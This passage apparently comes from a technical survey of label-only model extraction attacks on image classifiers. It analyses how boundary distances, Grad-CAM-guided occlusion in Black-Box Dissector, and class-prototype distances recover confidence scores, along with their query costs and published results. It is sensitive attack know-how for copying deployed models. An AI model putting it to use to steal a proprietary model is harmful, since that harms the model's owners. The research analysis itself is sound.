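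Part of the gain did not depend on querying the target model. Sample distances, which require no queries, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.38 points, over a third of the 1.02 points gained with minimal boundary distances. On Flowers102, the corresponding gains were 1.00 and 1.59 points. Giving every class except the predicted one the same score would have been a useful extra control, because it would separate the benefit of softer labels from the benefit of knowing which classes are close.

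A comparison on CIFAR-100 raises the same doubt. The substitute trained on recovered scores reached 77.31%, while one trained by a self-distillation method, with no separate target, reached 77.23%. Wang also trained the first substitute on extra altered copies of the training images, and does not mention doing so for the other methods. However, using a stronger target raised the result to 78.65%, which suggests that the substitute did learn something from the target.

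As a more direct check, Wang compared average distances between classes with the target's average softmax outputs. The two maps look similar, and the digits 4 and 9, for example, are close in both. But class averages don't show whether the scores are right for a particular image, and training on soft labels is useful mainly because the labels differ from image to image.

### How many queries the scores require

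Wang tried 1,000 to 20,000 queries for the minimal boundary distance but didn't say explicitly whether this is the number per image. It cannot be the total, because each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images needs its own soft label. Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022) confirm in *IDEAL* that the number is per image, saying that the soft label for a single MNIST image takes about 1,000 queries.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Queries per image | Total for 50,000 images |
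|---|---|---|
| Sample distance | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary distance | About 100 | About 5 million |
| Minimal boundary distance, lowest setting | 1,000 | 50 million |
| Minimal boundary distance, highest setting | 20,000 | 1 billion |

The real totals may be higher still. Estimating the boundary's direction once takes 200 queries, so doing it once for each of CIFAR-10's nine rival classes takes 1,800, more than the lowest query setting allows. For the 101 rival classes in Flowers102 it takes 20,200, more than the highest setting allows. Either many of the boundary points never moved, or the query counts apply to each pair of image and rival class, in which case the totals for the minimal boundary distance on CIFAR-10 would be 450 million to 9 billion.

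Wang calls the method query-efficient because accuracy changes little between 2,000 and 20,000 queries, and the plain boundary distance works reasonably well with about 100. More queries shorten the measured distances but hardly change their ratios, which determine how the scores of the losing classes compare. This is a good reason to use fewer queries. Even so, at 100 queries per image, an attacker limited to 50,000 queries could cover only 500 images, and could have used those queries to label new images instead.

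### Without the training data

The zero-shot version in Wang's title is closer to actual extraction because it starts without real images. Wang assumes that training images usually lie farther from the decision boundary than random noise does. The method starts with random noise images, finds the nearest boundary point for each, and moves the image away from that point. Wang ran 40 rounds for MNIST, where the images begin to look like digits, and 100 for CIFAR-10. Wang made 8,000 images per class and computed soft labels for them from minimal boundary distances, using 5,000 queries each.

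The substitutes reached 96.54% on MNIST, 72.31% on Fashion-MNIST and 59.46% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure falls to 37.58% without shifted, flipped and rotated copies of the images. Unmodified noise images gave 13.53%, and 14.79% with the target's real scores, so the choice of images mattered far more than the scores on CIFAR-10. Wang did not train a substitute on the generated images with hard labels alone, so the experiment can't show how much the recovered scores contributed.

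Computing the scores for 80,000 generated images at 5,000 queries each takes 400 million queries, not counting those used to make the images. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, put the total at 4 billion. Their method trains an image generator alongside the substitute and uses the hard labels directly. With the same pair of architectures and a target of similar accuracy, it reached 67.03% on CIFAR-10 with about 8 million queries. This shows that an attacker can do better without the scores while using one five-hundredth of the queries, but it doesn't isolate the value of the scores, because the method also differs from Wang's in other ways.

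The zero-shot method mostly fails with small query budgets. Zhang and colleagues gave it 25,000 queries on MNIST and 250,000 on CIFAR-10, and the substitute models reached 37.33% and 32.18%, respectively. At 1,000 queries per soft label, the MNIST budget is enough to label 25 images.

### How reliable a boundary distance is

Research on membership inference has tested boundary distances more thoroughly. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses the distance as a stand-in for confidence and predicts that an input was a training example if it lies far enough from the boundary. In its experiments, rough distance estimates from Gaussian noise worked almost as well as a proper search for the boundary.

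Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, found two weaknesses in the shortest distance to the boundary. The first is that it is hard to measure. In one example on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the measured distance after 500 queries was 0.426 for a member and 0.570 for a non-member. After 1,000 queries the order had reversed, with 0.490 for the member and 0.109 for the non-member. They conclude that a reliable measurement takes at least 1,000 queries. That figure is for the nearest boundary of any class, whereas Wang's method needs a distance for each rival class.

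The second weakness remains even when the measurement is good. Some non-members are easy to classify and lie as far from the boundary as many members. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports the same problem. In tests by Li and colleagues, a boundary attack with 21,000 queries per input ranked a random member above a random non-member 72.6% of the time. Counting labels under noise did so 70.0% of the time with 300 queries. When the attacker could mistake at most 0.1% of non-members for members, the two attacks identified only 0.19% and 0.17% of members.

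Li and colleagues got better results by measuring how far each input could move towards a plain white image before its label changed, and comparing this with the same input's distance in 256 models they had trained without it. With 30 queries to the target per input, the attack identified 1.56% of members at the same false positive rate. They took equal steps instead of using a binary search, because the label can change several times along the line and a binary search can end at any of the changes. Wang's boundary distance relies on a binary search and has the same weakness.

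The overlap between members and non-members is evidence against treating the same distance as equally meaningful for every image, as Wang's third requirement does when it compares total distances between images. Differences between easy and hard images affect the second requirement less, because it only ranks the rivals of a single image. The overlap is weaker evidence that distance is a poor guide to confidence, since a target can also assign high confidence to inputs it never trained on.

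## Estimating scores by occluding parts of the image

Gaussian noise changes every pixel of an image slightly, and most of that change has no effect on the label. Occlusion completely covers one part of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a photograph has features of one bird species on the left and of another on the right, a patch can hide the left side so that the target model has to label the image from what remains.

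An attacker can place patches at random, query many covered copies of an image, and count the labels, just as with noisy copies. Or the attacker can cover the parts of the image that support the top class, hoping that a single extra query will return the runner-up. *Black-Box Dissector* takes the second approach and never estimates label frequencies from the target.

### Counting labels under random occlusion

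Let $m_1(x),\dots,m_N(x)$ be $N$ copies of an image $x$, each with a patch in a random place. The recovered score for class $k$ is the share of copies that the target labels $k$:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(m_i(x))=k\big]$$

Another set of random patches would give slightly different counts. If $p_k$ is the frequency that an unlimited number of patches would produce, the standard error of the estimate is

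$$\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{N}},$$

which is 0.04 for a frequency of 0.2 and 100 copies. The estimate will therefore fall between about 0.12 and 0.28 in 95% of cases.

Rare classes are harder to measure because the target may never return them. If a class has frequency 0.01, the chance of missing it in 100 queries is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 300 queries.

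| Copies per image | Standard error for a frequency of 0.2 | Chance of missing a class with frequency 0.01 | Queries for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 37% | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | Under 0.01% | 10 million |

The order of the losing classes is also uncertain. If two of these classes have frequencies of 0.12 and 0.08, counts from 100 copies will put them in the wrong order about 16% of the time and tie them another 6% of the time. An attacker who wants to avoid scores of exactly zero can add 1 to every class's count, but with 200 classes and 100 queries this reduces a frequency of 0.20 to 0.07.

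More queries reduce the sampling error, but they don't turn the frequency into a confidence score. The frequency depends on the size, shape and colour of the patch. Unlike a noise frequency, it can't be converted into a distance, because the effect of a patch depends on what it covers. The scale of the logits also remains unknown, as it does with any count of labels.

### When the patch itself determines the label

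Counting labels assumes that covering part of an image only removes evidence, but a convolutional network can't skip the covered area and processes the patch as part of the picture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) measured this effect by blacking out small squares of ImageNet photographs and recording the labels from ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

As more squares were removed, the model increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image removed, most predictions had little to do with the photograph. The labels changed quickly even when the least important squares were removed first. Other fill colours, patch sizes and patch shapes led to similar conclusions.

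An attacker who counted these labels would record a high score for "maze" on a photograph of a flatworm. Extra queries would make that score more precise but wouldn't correct it. A target model whose only classes are bird species can't output "maze", but the patches could still bias its labels towards some species. A single rectangle may distort the labels less than many scattered squares because it looks less like a grid, but it still adds edges and colours that were not in the picture.

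The problem was much smaller when Jain and colleagues retrained the network on images with half the squares removed. Occlusion counts should therefore be more informative if the target's owner trained it with random erasing, a form of data augmentation (altering training images to make a model more robust). The attacker usually won't know whether the owner did this.

### Finding the evidence with Grad-CAM

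Random patches waste many queries on background. A saliency map can show where the evidence for a class lies, and *Black-Box Dissector* computes one with a method by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Write $A^m_{ij}$ for the value of map $m$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of positions, and $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, the average effect of its values on the logit:

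$$\alpha^c_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^m_{ij}}$$

It then adds the maps together with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha^c_m A^m\Big)$$

Positive values mark places that raise the logit of class $c$. Negative values probably belong to other classes, so the ReLU removes them. The result is coarse, for example a 14 × 14 grid for the last convolutional layer of VGG, so it must be enlarged to the size of the image.

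A tiny network with two feature maps shows how occlusion can reveal the runner-up class. One map has a value of 4 in the top left corner, and the other has a value of 2 in the bottom right corner. All other values are zero. Each logit is a weighted sum of all the values in both maps.

| | Anna hummingbird | Common yellowthroat |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the top left map | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Weight of the bottom right map | −0.3 | 0.6 |
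| Logit for the whole image | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Saliency, top left | 2.0 | 0 |
| Saliency, bottom right | 0 | 1.2 |
| Logit with the top left covered | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The network labels the whole image "Anna hummingbird". The saliency map for that class highlights the top left corner, and covering the corner changes the label to "Common yellowthroat". Estimating scores from this change assumes that the patch reduces the hummingbird map to zero and activates nothing else. The experiments by Jain and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption.

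Grad-CAM needs the network's feature maps and gradients, and a label-only interface provides neither. Occlusion, an older technique, covers each part of the image in turn and records how the class score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two techniques produced very similar maps, but Grad-CAM took orders of magnitude less computation. Covering every position of a 14 × 14 grid would take 196 queries per image, and with a label-only target most would return the original label. The attacker therefore runs Grad-CAM on the substitute, which requires no queries to the target. The map then shows the evidence the substitute uses, which may differ from the target's.

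### What guidance does to the frequencies

Aiming the patches makes label changes more common, so their frequencies can't be interpreted as they would be under random occlusion. For example, if an image is divided into 16 squares and a patch covers one of them, the target might change its label from hummingbird to yellowthroat only when the patch covers one of two particular squares.

With random placement, the frequency of "yellowthroat" is 2/16, or 0.125. With a saliency map that sends 80% of the patches to those two squares, it is 0.80. Guidance has reversed the order of the two classes, even though the image and the target are the same. A better map would push the frequency closer to 1, so the frequency partly measures the quality of the map.

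An attacker who knows how likely guidance makes each square can correct for this by weighting each answer by the square's probability under random placement divided by its probability under guidance. The two important squares each have a probability of 0.0625 under random placement and 0.40 under guidance, so their answers get a weight of about 0.16. Answers for the other 14 squares get a weight of 4.375. The weighted frequency of "yellowthroat" is then 0.125 again, with a standard error of about 0.006 for 100 queries, compared with 0.033 for unguided patches.

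So combining guidance with the correction could let occlusion counting use far fewer queries. The correction requires every square to have some chance of being selected, but Grad-CAM sets many positions to exactly zero. The attacker could fix this by placing a few patches at random. *Black-Box Dissector* makes no such correction and doesn't need one, because it uses the labels of covered images directly as training data.

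### Guided erasing

*Black-Box Dissector*, which Wang and colleagues published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022, adds two steps to the usual loop of querying and training. Guided erasing makes new images for the target to label, and the substitute produces soft labels of its own. (This is a different Wang from the one who measured boundary distances.)

Each round of guided erasing works as follows:

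1. Query the target about a batch of new images and train the substitute on the labels.
2. For every image labelled so far, compute the substitute's Grad-CAM map for the class that the substitute ranks first.
3. Make $N$ copies of the image and replace a rectangle in each with random pixel values. The size and proportions of the rectangle are random, and its centre is more likely to fall where the map has high values.
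4. Keep the copy for which the substitute gives the target's original label the lowest probability.
5. Rank the kept copies from all images by the substitute's highest class probability. Query the target about the copies at the top of the list until the batch's budget runs out.
6. Train the substitute on the original and erased images together, with the target's hard label for each.

Steps 2 to 4 involve only the substitute, so a larger $N$ takes more computing time but no more queries. In the published pseudocode, new images and erased images have the same query budget in each round, so about half of the 30,000 queries go to erased images. That is roughly one extra query per original image, while occlusion counting might use 100.

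In the hummingbird image, "Common yellowthroat" scored almost as high as "Anna hummingbird" (0.1165 against 0.1364), and the saliency maps for the two classes cover different parts of the image. A substitute that trains only on the label "Anna hummingbird" learns nothing from the part that resembles a yellowthroat. If the attacker erases the hummingbird part and the target then predicts "Common yellowthroat", the substitute also gets a training example for that species.

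That answer identifies a likely rival but doesn't show how close its score was to the top one. The target could have given the yellowthroat 0.1165 or 0.001 on the original image and still returned the same two labels. If the substitute couldn't distinguish the original from the erased copy, its best fit to one example of each would be a probability of 0.5 for both species, whichever score was the real one.

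#### Choosing which erased images to query

According to the paper, the ranking in step 5 favours images whose label is likely to change. The formula doesn't guarantee that, because the substitute's highest probability can still belong to the original label. Take three erased images:

| Erased image | Probability of the original label | Highest probability of any other label | Value used for ranking |
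|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Image A comes first even though the substitute predicts that its label will stay the same. Ranking by the highest probability of any *other* label would put B first, which seems closer to the stated purpose. The formula as written may still help if the substitute's prediction for A is wrong, since a confident mistake is worth correcting.

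#### When the saliency map is wrong

A substitute trained on a few hundred images will often produce a poor map. The patch then covers something the target doesn't rely on, and the label stays the same. Wang and colleagues argue that the query is still useful, because the substitute must learn to give the same label without the evidence it had relied on. Ideally, it learns to use the evidence the target uses.

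They support this with saliency maps from successive stages of training. The substitute's early maps highlight the wrong areas, and its later ones look more like the target's. But these are a few selected pictures, and a substitute's maps would probably come to look somewhat like the target's as it learned from more labels, even without erasing.

The label can stay the same even when the map is right, because the rectangle may be too small or the image may contain the same evidence in two places, such as two birds of the same species. A wrong map can also produce a changed label if the patch introduces features of its own. The attacker can't use the labels to tell these cases apart, and the substitute trains on all of them in the same way.

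### Soft labels averaged from the substitute

The other addition produces scores without querying the target. For an image that the target has not labelled, Wang and colleagues make $N$ copies $u_1(x),\dots,u_N(x)$ with rectangles in uniformly random positions, and average the substitute's own probabilities $q$:

$$\tilde y_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_k\big(u_i(x)\big)$$

If the substitute gives the yellowthroat scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.25 on three copies, the average is 0.10. A new substitute then trains on these averaged soft labels and the target's hard labels for the original and erased images. The paper calls this *self-knowledge distillation* because the model learns from an earlier version of itself.

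The formula resembles occlusion counting but uses the substitute's predictions instead of the target's. The target affects the result only through the hard labels used earlier to train the substitute. If those labels contained no evidence that two species look alike, averaging cannot supply it.

Guided erasing gives the attacker more hard labels, and averaging gives them scores that never came from the target, so neither measures the target's probabilities. *Black-Box Dissector* trains a better substitute from labels, but it produces no recovered scores to compare with the real ones.

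Averaging can still help, because training on hard labels encourages overfitting. The target model assigns labels to ImageNet photographs that often show none of its classes, and training on one-hot vectors pushes the substitute towards full confidence in all of those labels. Wang and colleagues plotted the training and test losses on CIFAR-10 and found that the substitute generalised better with the averaged soft labels. Training on the averages also encourages the substitute to make similar predictions when part of an image is missing.

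*Label smoothing* is a much simpler way to soften the targets, and a useful baseline for any recovered score. It takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the one-hot vector and divides it equally among all $K$ classes:

$$y_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k=c] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 200 species, the hummingbird gets a target of 0.9005 and every other species gets 0.0005. If the substitute gives the yellowthroat a probability of 0.05, the gradient for its logit is $0.05 - 0.0005 = 0.0495$, so training still lowers that logit almost as strongly as with a hard label. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence but doesn't indicate which classes are close.

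### Results on four datasets

The targets were ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers, images of 200 bird species, and Caltech256, which covers 256 kinds of object. In the main experiments, the substitutes were also ResNet-34 networks, and the budget was 30,000 images, counting both ImageNet photographs and their partly erased copies.

Wang and colleagues first measured how much accuracy earlier attacks lose when the target returns only labels. The table shows the average test accuracy of five attack variants.

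| Target's task | With all scores | With labels only | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.21% | 74.50% | 5.71 |
| House numbers | 92.07% | 84.03% | 8.04 |
| Caltech256 | 68.00% | 53.37% | 14.63 |
| Bird species | 57.54% | 27.04% | 30.50 |

The loss was much larger for the two tasks with many classes, and largest for birds, where many species look alike. The biggest loss for a single variant was 31.12 points. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as the interface returned scores for fewer classes, so the scores of the lower-ranked classes were useful to these attacks.

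The next table compares *Black-Box Dissector* with the best of the earlier variants on each task. The paper tests its method with randomly chosen images and with *k-center* selection, which picks images spread widely across the substitute's feature space.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Caltech256 | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack, all scores | 81.42% | 93.62% | 74.42% | 65.34% |
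| Best earlier attack, labels only | 75.62% | 89.85% | 58.84% | 34.64% |
| *Black-Box Dissector*, random images | 80.47% | 91.57% | 59.91% | 35.24% |
| *Black-Box Dissector*, k-center images | 79.27% | 90.68% | 62.72% | 42.91% |
| Gain over the best earlier label-only attack | 4.85 | 1.72 | 3.88 | 8.27 |
| Share of the gap to all scores closed | 84% | 46% | 25% | 27% |

The gains are for the better of the two versions on each task. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, such as 1.86 points for house numbers, which is the gain in fidelity. Fidelity rose by 5.42 points on CIFAR-10, 3.93 on Caltech256 and 9.01 on birds.

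The gain in points was largest for birds, but the last row of the table is less favourable. On CIFAR-10, the attack nearly matched earlier attacks that had every score. On the two tasks with hundreds of classes, where the missing scores mattered most, about three quarters of the gap to those attacks remained. One would expect this if an extra label can reveal one rival class but not the relative scores of many.

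The bird result depends partly on image selection. With random images, the attack was only 0.60 points better than the best earlier one, which used k-center selection. When both used k-center, the difference was 8.27 points, so erasing and averaging also seem to help.

The substitute's architecture also affects the result. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of *Black-Box Dissector* varied less between architectures than that of the other attacks tested, as the paper emphasises. It was about as accurate with a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 as with a ResNet-34, and it reached 75.22% with VGG-16, where the others reached at most 53.52%. With a DenseNet, however, it reached 74.43%, while two earlier attacks reached 78.50% and 79.09%.

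Wang and colleagues also copied a waste classifier sold through AWS. On a public test set of 2,527 images, their substitute was 12.63 and 7.32 points more accurate than those from earlier attacks. Their attack also lost less accuracy than competing attacks when tested against defences.

### Which parts of the attack help

Ablations that removed or replaced one part of the method at a time show that guided erasing accounted for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10.

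| Version | Test accuracy | Difference from the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 80.47% | |
| Without guided erasing | 76.12% | −4.35 |
| Random erasing instead of guided erasing | 77.11% | −3.36 |
| Without averaged soft labels | 79.02% | −1.45 |
| Doubled weight decay instead of averaged soft labels | 80.09% | −0.38 |

The attack lost 4.35 points without guided erasing, which left it only half a point better than the best earlier attack. Random erasing recovered 0.99 of the lost points, and guidance accounted for the other 3.36. Removing guided erasing also caused a large drop in an ablation on bird species.

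The importance of guidance is a little surprising given the experiments by Jain and colleagues. They covered the regions that an explanation method ranked as most important to a ResNet-50, then did the same using rankings made for other networks and random rankings. The labels changed at about the same rate in every case. However, they counted label changes, while the ablation measured what a substitute learned, so guided patches might produce better training examples even if they don't change labels more often.

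Another explanation doesn't involve rival classes. Step 4 keeps the erased copy for which the substitute has the least confidence in the known label, so it tends to select images that the substitute gets wrong. Labels for such images are useful to almost any learner, whether or not they reveal a close rival. Training one substitute only on erased images whose label changed, and another only on an equal number whose label stayed the same, could separate the two effects.

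The evidence for the averaged soft labels is weaker. Weight decay is a standard penalty that keeps a network's weights small, and it contains no information about the target. Doubling it recovered almost three quarters of the points lost without the soft labels (1.07 of 1.45). This suggests much of the soft labels' benefit came from regularisation. The remaining 0.38 points correspond to 38 of the 10,000 test images.

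### Later comparisons

Two later papers include *Black-Box Dissector* as a baseline, but neither is a clean replication. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) trained five substitutes with different architectures and queried the images on which they disagreed. It used the same kind of target as *Black-Box Dissector*, with the same pool of photographs and budget of 30,000 hard labels.

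| Test accuracy | *Black-Box Dissector*, best version | *Army of Thieves*, best version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.47% | 83.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.32% | 50.09% |
| Caltech256 | 63.75% | 68.21% |
| Bird species | 44.43% | 45.85% |

Jindal and colleagues list all the figures in this table. Their figures for *Black-Box Dissector* on Caltech256 and birds are higher than those in the earlier table, probably because that paper went through several versions. The higher figures would raise its gains over earlier attacks to 4.91 and 9.79 points.

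*Black-Box Dissector*'s reported accuracy of 14.32% on CIFAR-100 is hard to believe. Selecting images at random reached 43.0% on the same task, and *Black-Box Dissector* spends about half of its budget on ordinary images, so even useless erased images should not have reduced its accuracy that much. Jindal and colleagues don't explain the figure. A failed run or a badly chosen setting seems more likely than a real weakness of this size.

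The comparison does show that results depend heavily on the choice of substitute. One of the five, an EfficientNet, reached 87.61% on CIFAR-10 without occlusion or soft labels. The ResNet among the five reached only 74.21%, about six points less than *Black-Box Dissector* with a similar network. An attacker who wants accuracy may therefore gain more from a stronger architecture than from guided erasing. However, adversarial examples made with the EfficientNet fooled the target only 54.81% of the time, compared with 76.63% for those made with *Black-Box Dissector*'s ResNet.

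Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, tested *Black-Box Dissector* on birds with 20,000 real images. It reached 30.46%, compared with 25.92% for a basic attack that queried each image once. The paper lists 300,000 queries for *Black-Box Dissector* and 20,000 for the basic attack. Zhao, Deng and colleagues chose the 300,000 figure to slightly exceed their own method's query count, and it is ten times the query limit in the original *Black-Box Dissector* experiments.

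The paper's "hard-label" setting also returns the probability of the top class, so it isn't label-only in the sense used here. The paper's own method depends on that probability, because it divides an image into regions of similar pixels, changes each region very slightly, and measures how the output responds. It reached 34.12% with about 271,000 queries. Changes that small would almost never alter the top label, so label-only methods have to cover a region completely.

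### Transformers and text

The targets in *Black-Box Dissector* were convolutional networks, apart from the commercial classifier, whose architecture is hidden. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as a sequence, are much less affected by occlusion. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested this by blacking out random patches of ImageNet photographs. A small transformer still classified 70% of the images correctly with half of each one blacked out, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size. A larger transformer classified 37% correctly with 90% of each image blacked out.

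A patch that often changes a convolutional network's label would therefore rarely change a transformer's. The transformer would return the original label for almost every randomly occluded image, and the recovered scores would be close to a one-hot vector unless the attacker covered most of the image. The label changes that did occur might be more informative, because Jain and colleagues found that when a transformer's label changed, the new class was usually related to the original one. But they removed patches from the network's input sequence, whereas an attacker has to send a complete image and can only paint over patches.

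Guidance from a substitute model could also be less reliable. When Jain and colleagues covered the regions that mattered most to a ResNet, a transformer's labels hardly changed, and no more than when they covered random regions. An attacker using a convolutional substitute against a transformer would have this problem, and would probably need a transformer substitute instead.

For text, an attacker could delete words and count how often the target assigns each label to the shortened versions. Deletion leaves no patch that the target could classify as content, but it can change the meaning of the remaining words. Deleting "not" from "not good", for example, leaves "good", and the label may change only because the meaning has reversed, rather than because the target had low confidence in the original label.

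## Estimating scores from distances to class prototypes

Prototype distances reuse labels that the attacker has already collected, so they avoid the extra queries that counting label changes requires for every image. For each label, such as "Anna hummingbird", the attacker computes a *prototype* by averaging the feature vectors of all the images that the target gave that label. If a hummingbird image also lies close to the yellowthroat prototype, "Common yellowthroat" gets the second-highest score.

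### The procedure

1. Choose a network that turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, usually the values just before its final layer. This can be the current substitute or a public pretrained model. The target's own features are not available.
2. Group the transfer set by the label that the target returned. Write $S_k$ for the images labelled $k$.
3. Average the feature vectors in each group to get the prototype:
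$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x\in S_k}\phi(x)$$
4. Measure the squared distance from the image to each prototype, $d_k^2 = \lVert \phi(x)-c_k\rVert^2$.
5. Apply a softmax to the negative distances:
$$p_k = \frac{\exp(-d_k^2/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j^2/T)}$$

Three classes at squared distances 1, 2 and 4 get these scores:

| Squared distance | Score at $T=1$ | Score at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
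| 2 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

As with boundary distances, the scores depend on the units. Doubling every feature multiplies the squared distances by four, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. In the example, the top score at $T=1$ would rise from 0.71 to 0.98.

The procedure takes little computation. With 30,000 labelled images and 200 bird species, each prototype is the mean of 150 images on average, and scoring an image takes 200 distance calculations. The attacker can also score images that the target has never labelled.

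### A linear classifier in feature space

The formula comes from few-shot classification, where a model has to recognise new classes from a few examples of each. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) trained a network to make each class cluster around its average. In each training step they picked some classes at random, computed prototypes from a few images of each, and adjusted the network to give other images of those classes a high score for the right class. An attacker normally takes features from a network trained without this method, so the classes may not cluster as neatly.

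Expanding the square shows what kind of classifier the formula produces:

$$-\lVert \phi(x)-c_k\rVert^2 = -\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x) + 2c_k\cdot\phi(x) - c_k\cdot c_k$$

The term $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is a logit for each class that is linear in the features:

$$z_k = \frac{2c_k\cdot\phi(x) - c_k\cdot c_k}{T}$$

The final layer of an ordinary neural network has the same form, except that training sets its weights and biases freely. The substitute could therefore have produced any prototype scores computed from its own features by using a different final layer. The target affects these scores only through the hard labels used to group the images.

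The prototypes add no information about the target beyond its labels, but they may help because an average of 150 images is less sensitive to any one label than freely trained weights are. If the features come from a public model, the scores also reflect what that model has learned about which images look alike.

The softmax also has a statistical interpretation, which *Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning* (2022) uses to explain why an average is a suitable class prototype. Suppose that the feature vectors of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every feature and every class, and that all classes are equally common. Then $p_k$ at $T=2\sigma^2$ is the probability that an image with these features belongs to class $k$. In extraction, an image belongs to class $k$ if the target returned that label for it.

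### Setting the temperature

If the features matched the Gaussian description, the attacker could calculate the temperature from their spread. With 512 features and an average squared distance of 256 between images and their own prototypes, the variance per feature would be 0.5 and the temperature 1. Real features rarely match that description, so it is safer to fit the temperature to the target's labels.

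To choose the temperature, the attacker computes prototypes from, say, 80% of the transfer set and picks the temperature that minimizes the average of $-\log p_c$ on the other 20%, where $c$ is the label the target returned. If the fit is good, the target will have returned the top-scoring label for about 70% of the images whose top score is 0.7.

That 70% measures how well the attacker's features predict the target's labels, not how confident the target is. Suppose the features are so good that the nearest prototype always matches the returned label. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fitted scores become one-hot vectors, even if the target gave its top two classes 0.55 and 0.45. Better features can therefore make the recovered scores less useful as soft labels.

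An attacker who only wants better training targets can avoid this by treating the temperature as a training setting. They train several substitutes with different temperatures and keep the one that agrees most often with the target model on held-out images. This takes more computing time but no more queries, and the target model's absolute confidence stays unknown.

The images used for fitting have to be separate from those used for the prototypes, because including an image in the average moves the prototype closer to it. In a group of $n$ images, the distance from an image to its prototype is $(n-1)/n$ of the distance to the average of the other images. This hardly matters for 150 images, but with two images it halves the distance and cuts the squared distance to a quarter. When scoring the transfer set, the attacker can correct for this by multiplying each image's distance to its own prototype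 by $n/(n-1)$.

### When the nearest prototype disagrees with the label

Suppose the target labels an image "Anna hummingbird", but the squared distances are 2 to the hummingbird prototype, 1 to the yellowthroat and 4 to a third species. At $T=1$, the estimated scores are 0.26 for the hummingbird and 0.71 for the yellowthroat. The attacker knows this order is wrong, because the target must have scored the hummingbird highest to return that label.

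One remedy is to mix the prototype scores with the returned label $c$:

$$y_k = \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[k=c] + (1-\lambda)\,p_k$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the hummingbird gets 0.63, the yellowthroat 0.35 and the third species 0.02. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 always keeps the returned label in first place, though any value above 0.31 is enough in this example.

Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, analysed mixtures of this kind. They measured the error of the mixed label by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the attacker wants to match the target's softmax output $p^*$, the same algebra gives

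$$D(p^*\,\Vert\,y) = D_{\text{top}} + (1-p^*_c)\,D_{\text{others}}.$$

$D_{\text{top}}$ depends only on the score that the mixture gives to class $c$, and $D_{\text{others}}$ depends only on how the mixture divides the remaining score among the other classes. Changing $\lambda$ changes the top score but not the proportions among the other classes, which come entirely from the prototypes.

The attacker therefore doesn't need the prototype score of the returned class. They can choose a top score $h$ and divide the remaining $1-h$ among the other classes in proportion to their prototype scores. With $h=0.6$, the hummingbird gets 0.60, the yellowthroat 0.38 and the third species 0.02. These proportions may be reasonable even though the prototypes can't determine the right value of $h$.

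Sugiyama and Uchida also tested how much information about rival classes improves a classifier. On eight datasets, they trained a network to act as the true distribution and drew hard labels at random from its outputs. They then trained classifiers on samples of at most 10,000 examples. Targets of 0.9 for the hard label and 0.1 for the true runner-up gave higher accuracy than hard labels, label smoothing or self-distillation on every dataset and at every sample size. Dividing the 0.1 equally between the two closest rivals also beat those methods, and generally worked better than using only the runner-up on image datasets. Information about which classes are close can evidently improve a classifier even without their exact scores.

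In these experiments, however, the runner-up came from the true distribution. The paper also tested two *label enhancement* methods, which estimate the missing scores from hard labels alone. Such methods compare an example's label with those of its neighbours in feature space, which is close to what prototype scores do. The two methods did no better than label smoothing and sometimes did worse, and their results varied a lot between runs. They might do better in extraction, because a target returns its top class every time, whereas the labels in this experiment were random draws. Even so, the result is a reason to compare prototype scores with label smoothing before crediting them with any gain.

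### Evidence from related experiments

There is little direct evidence that prototype scores resemble a target's real scores. *Enhance Model Stealing Attack via Label Refining* by Wang and Lin (2022) appears to apply prototype distances to label-only extraction, though its formula may differ from the one above.

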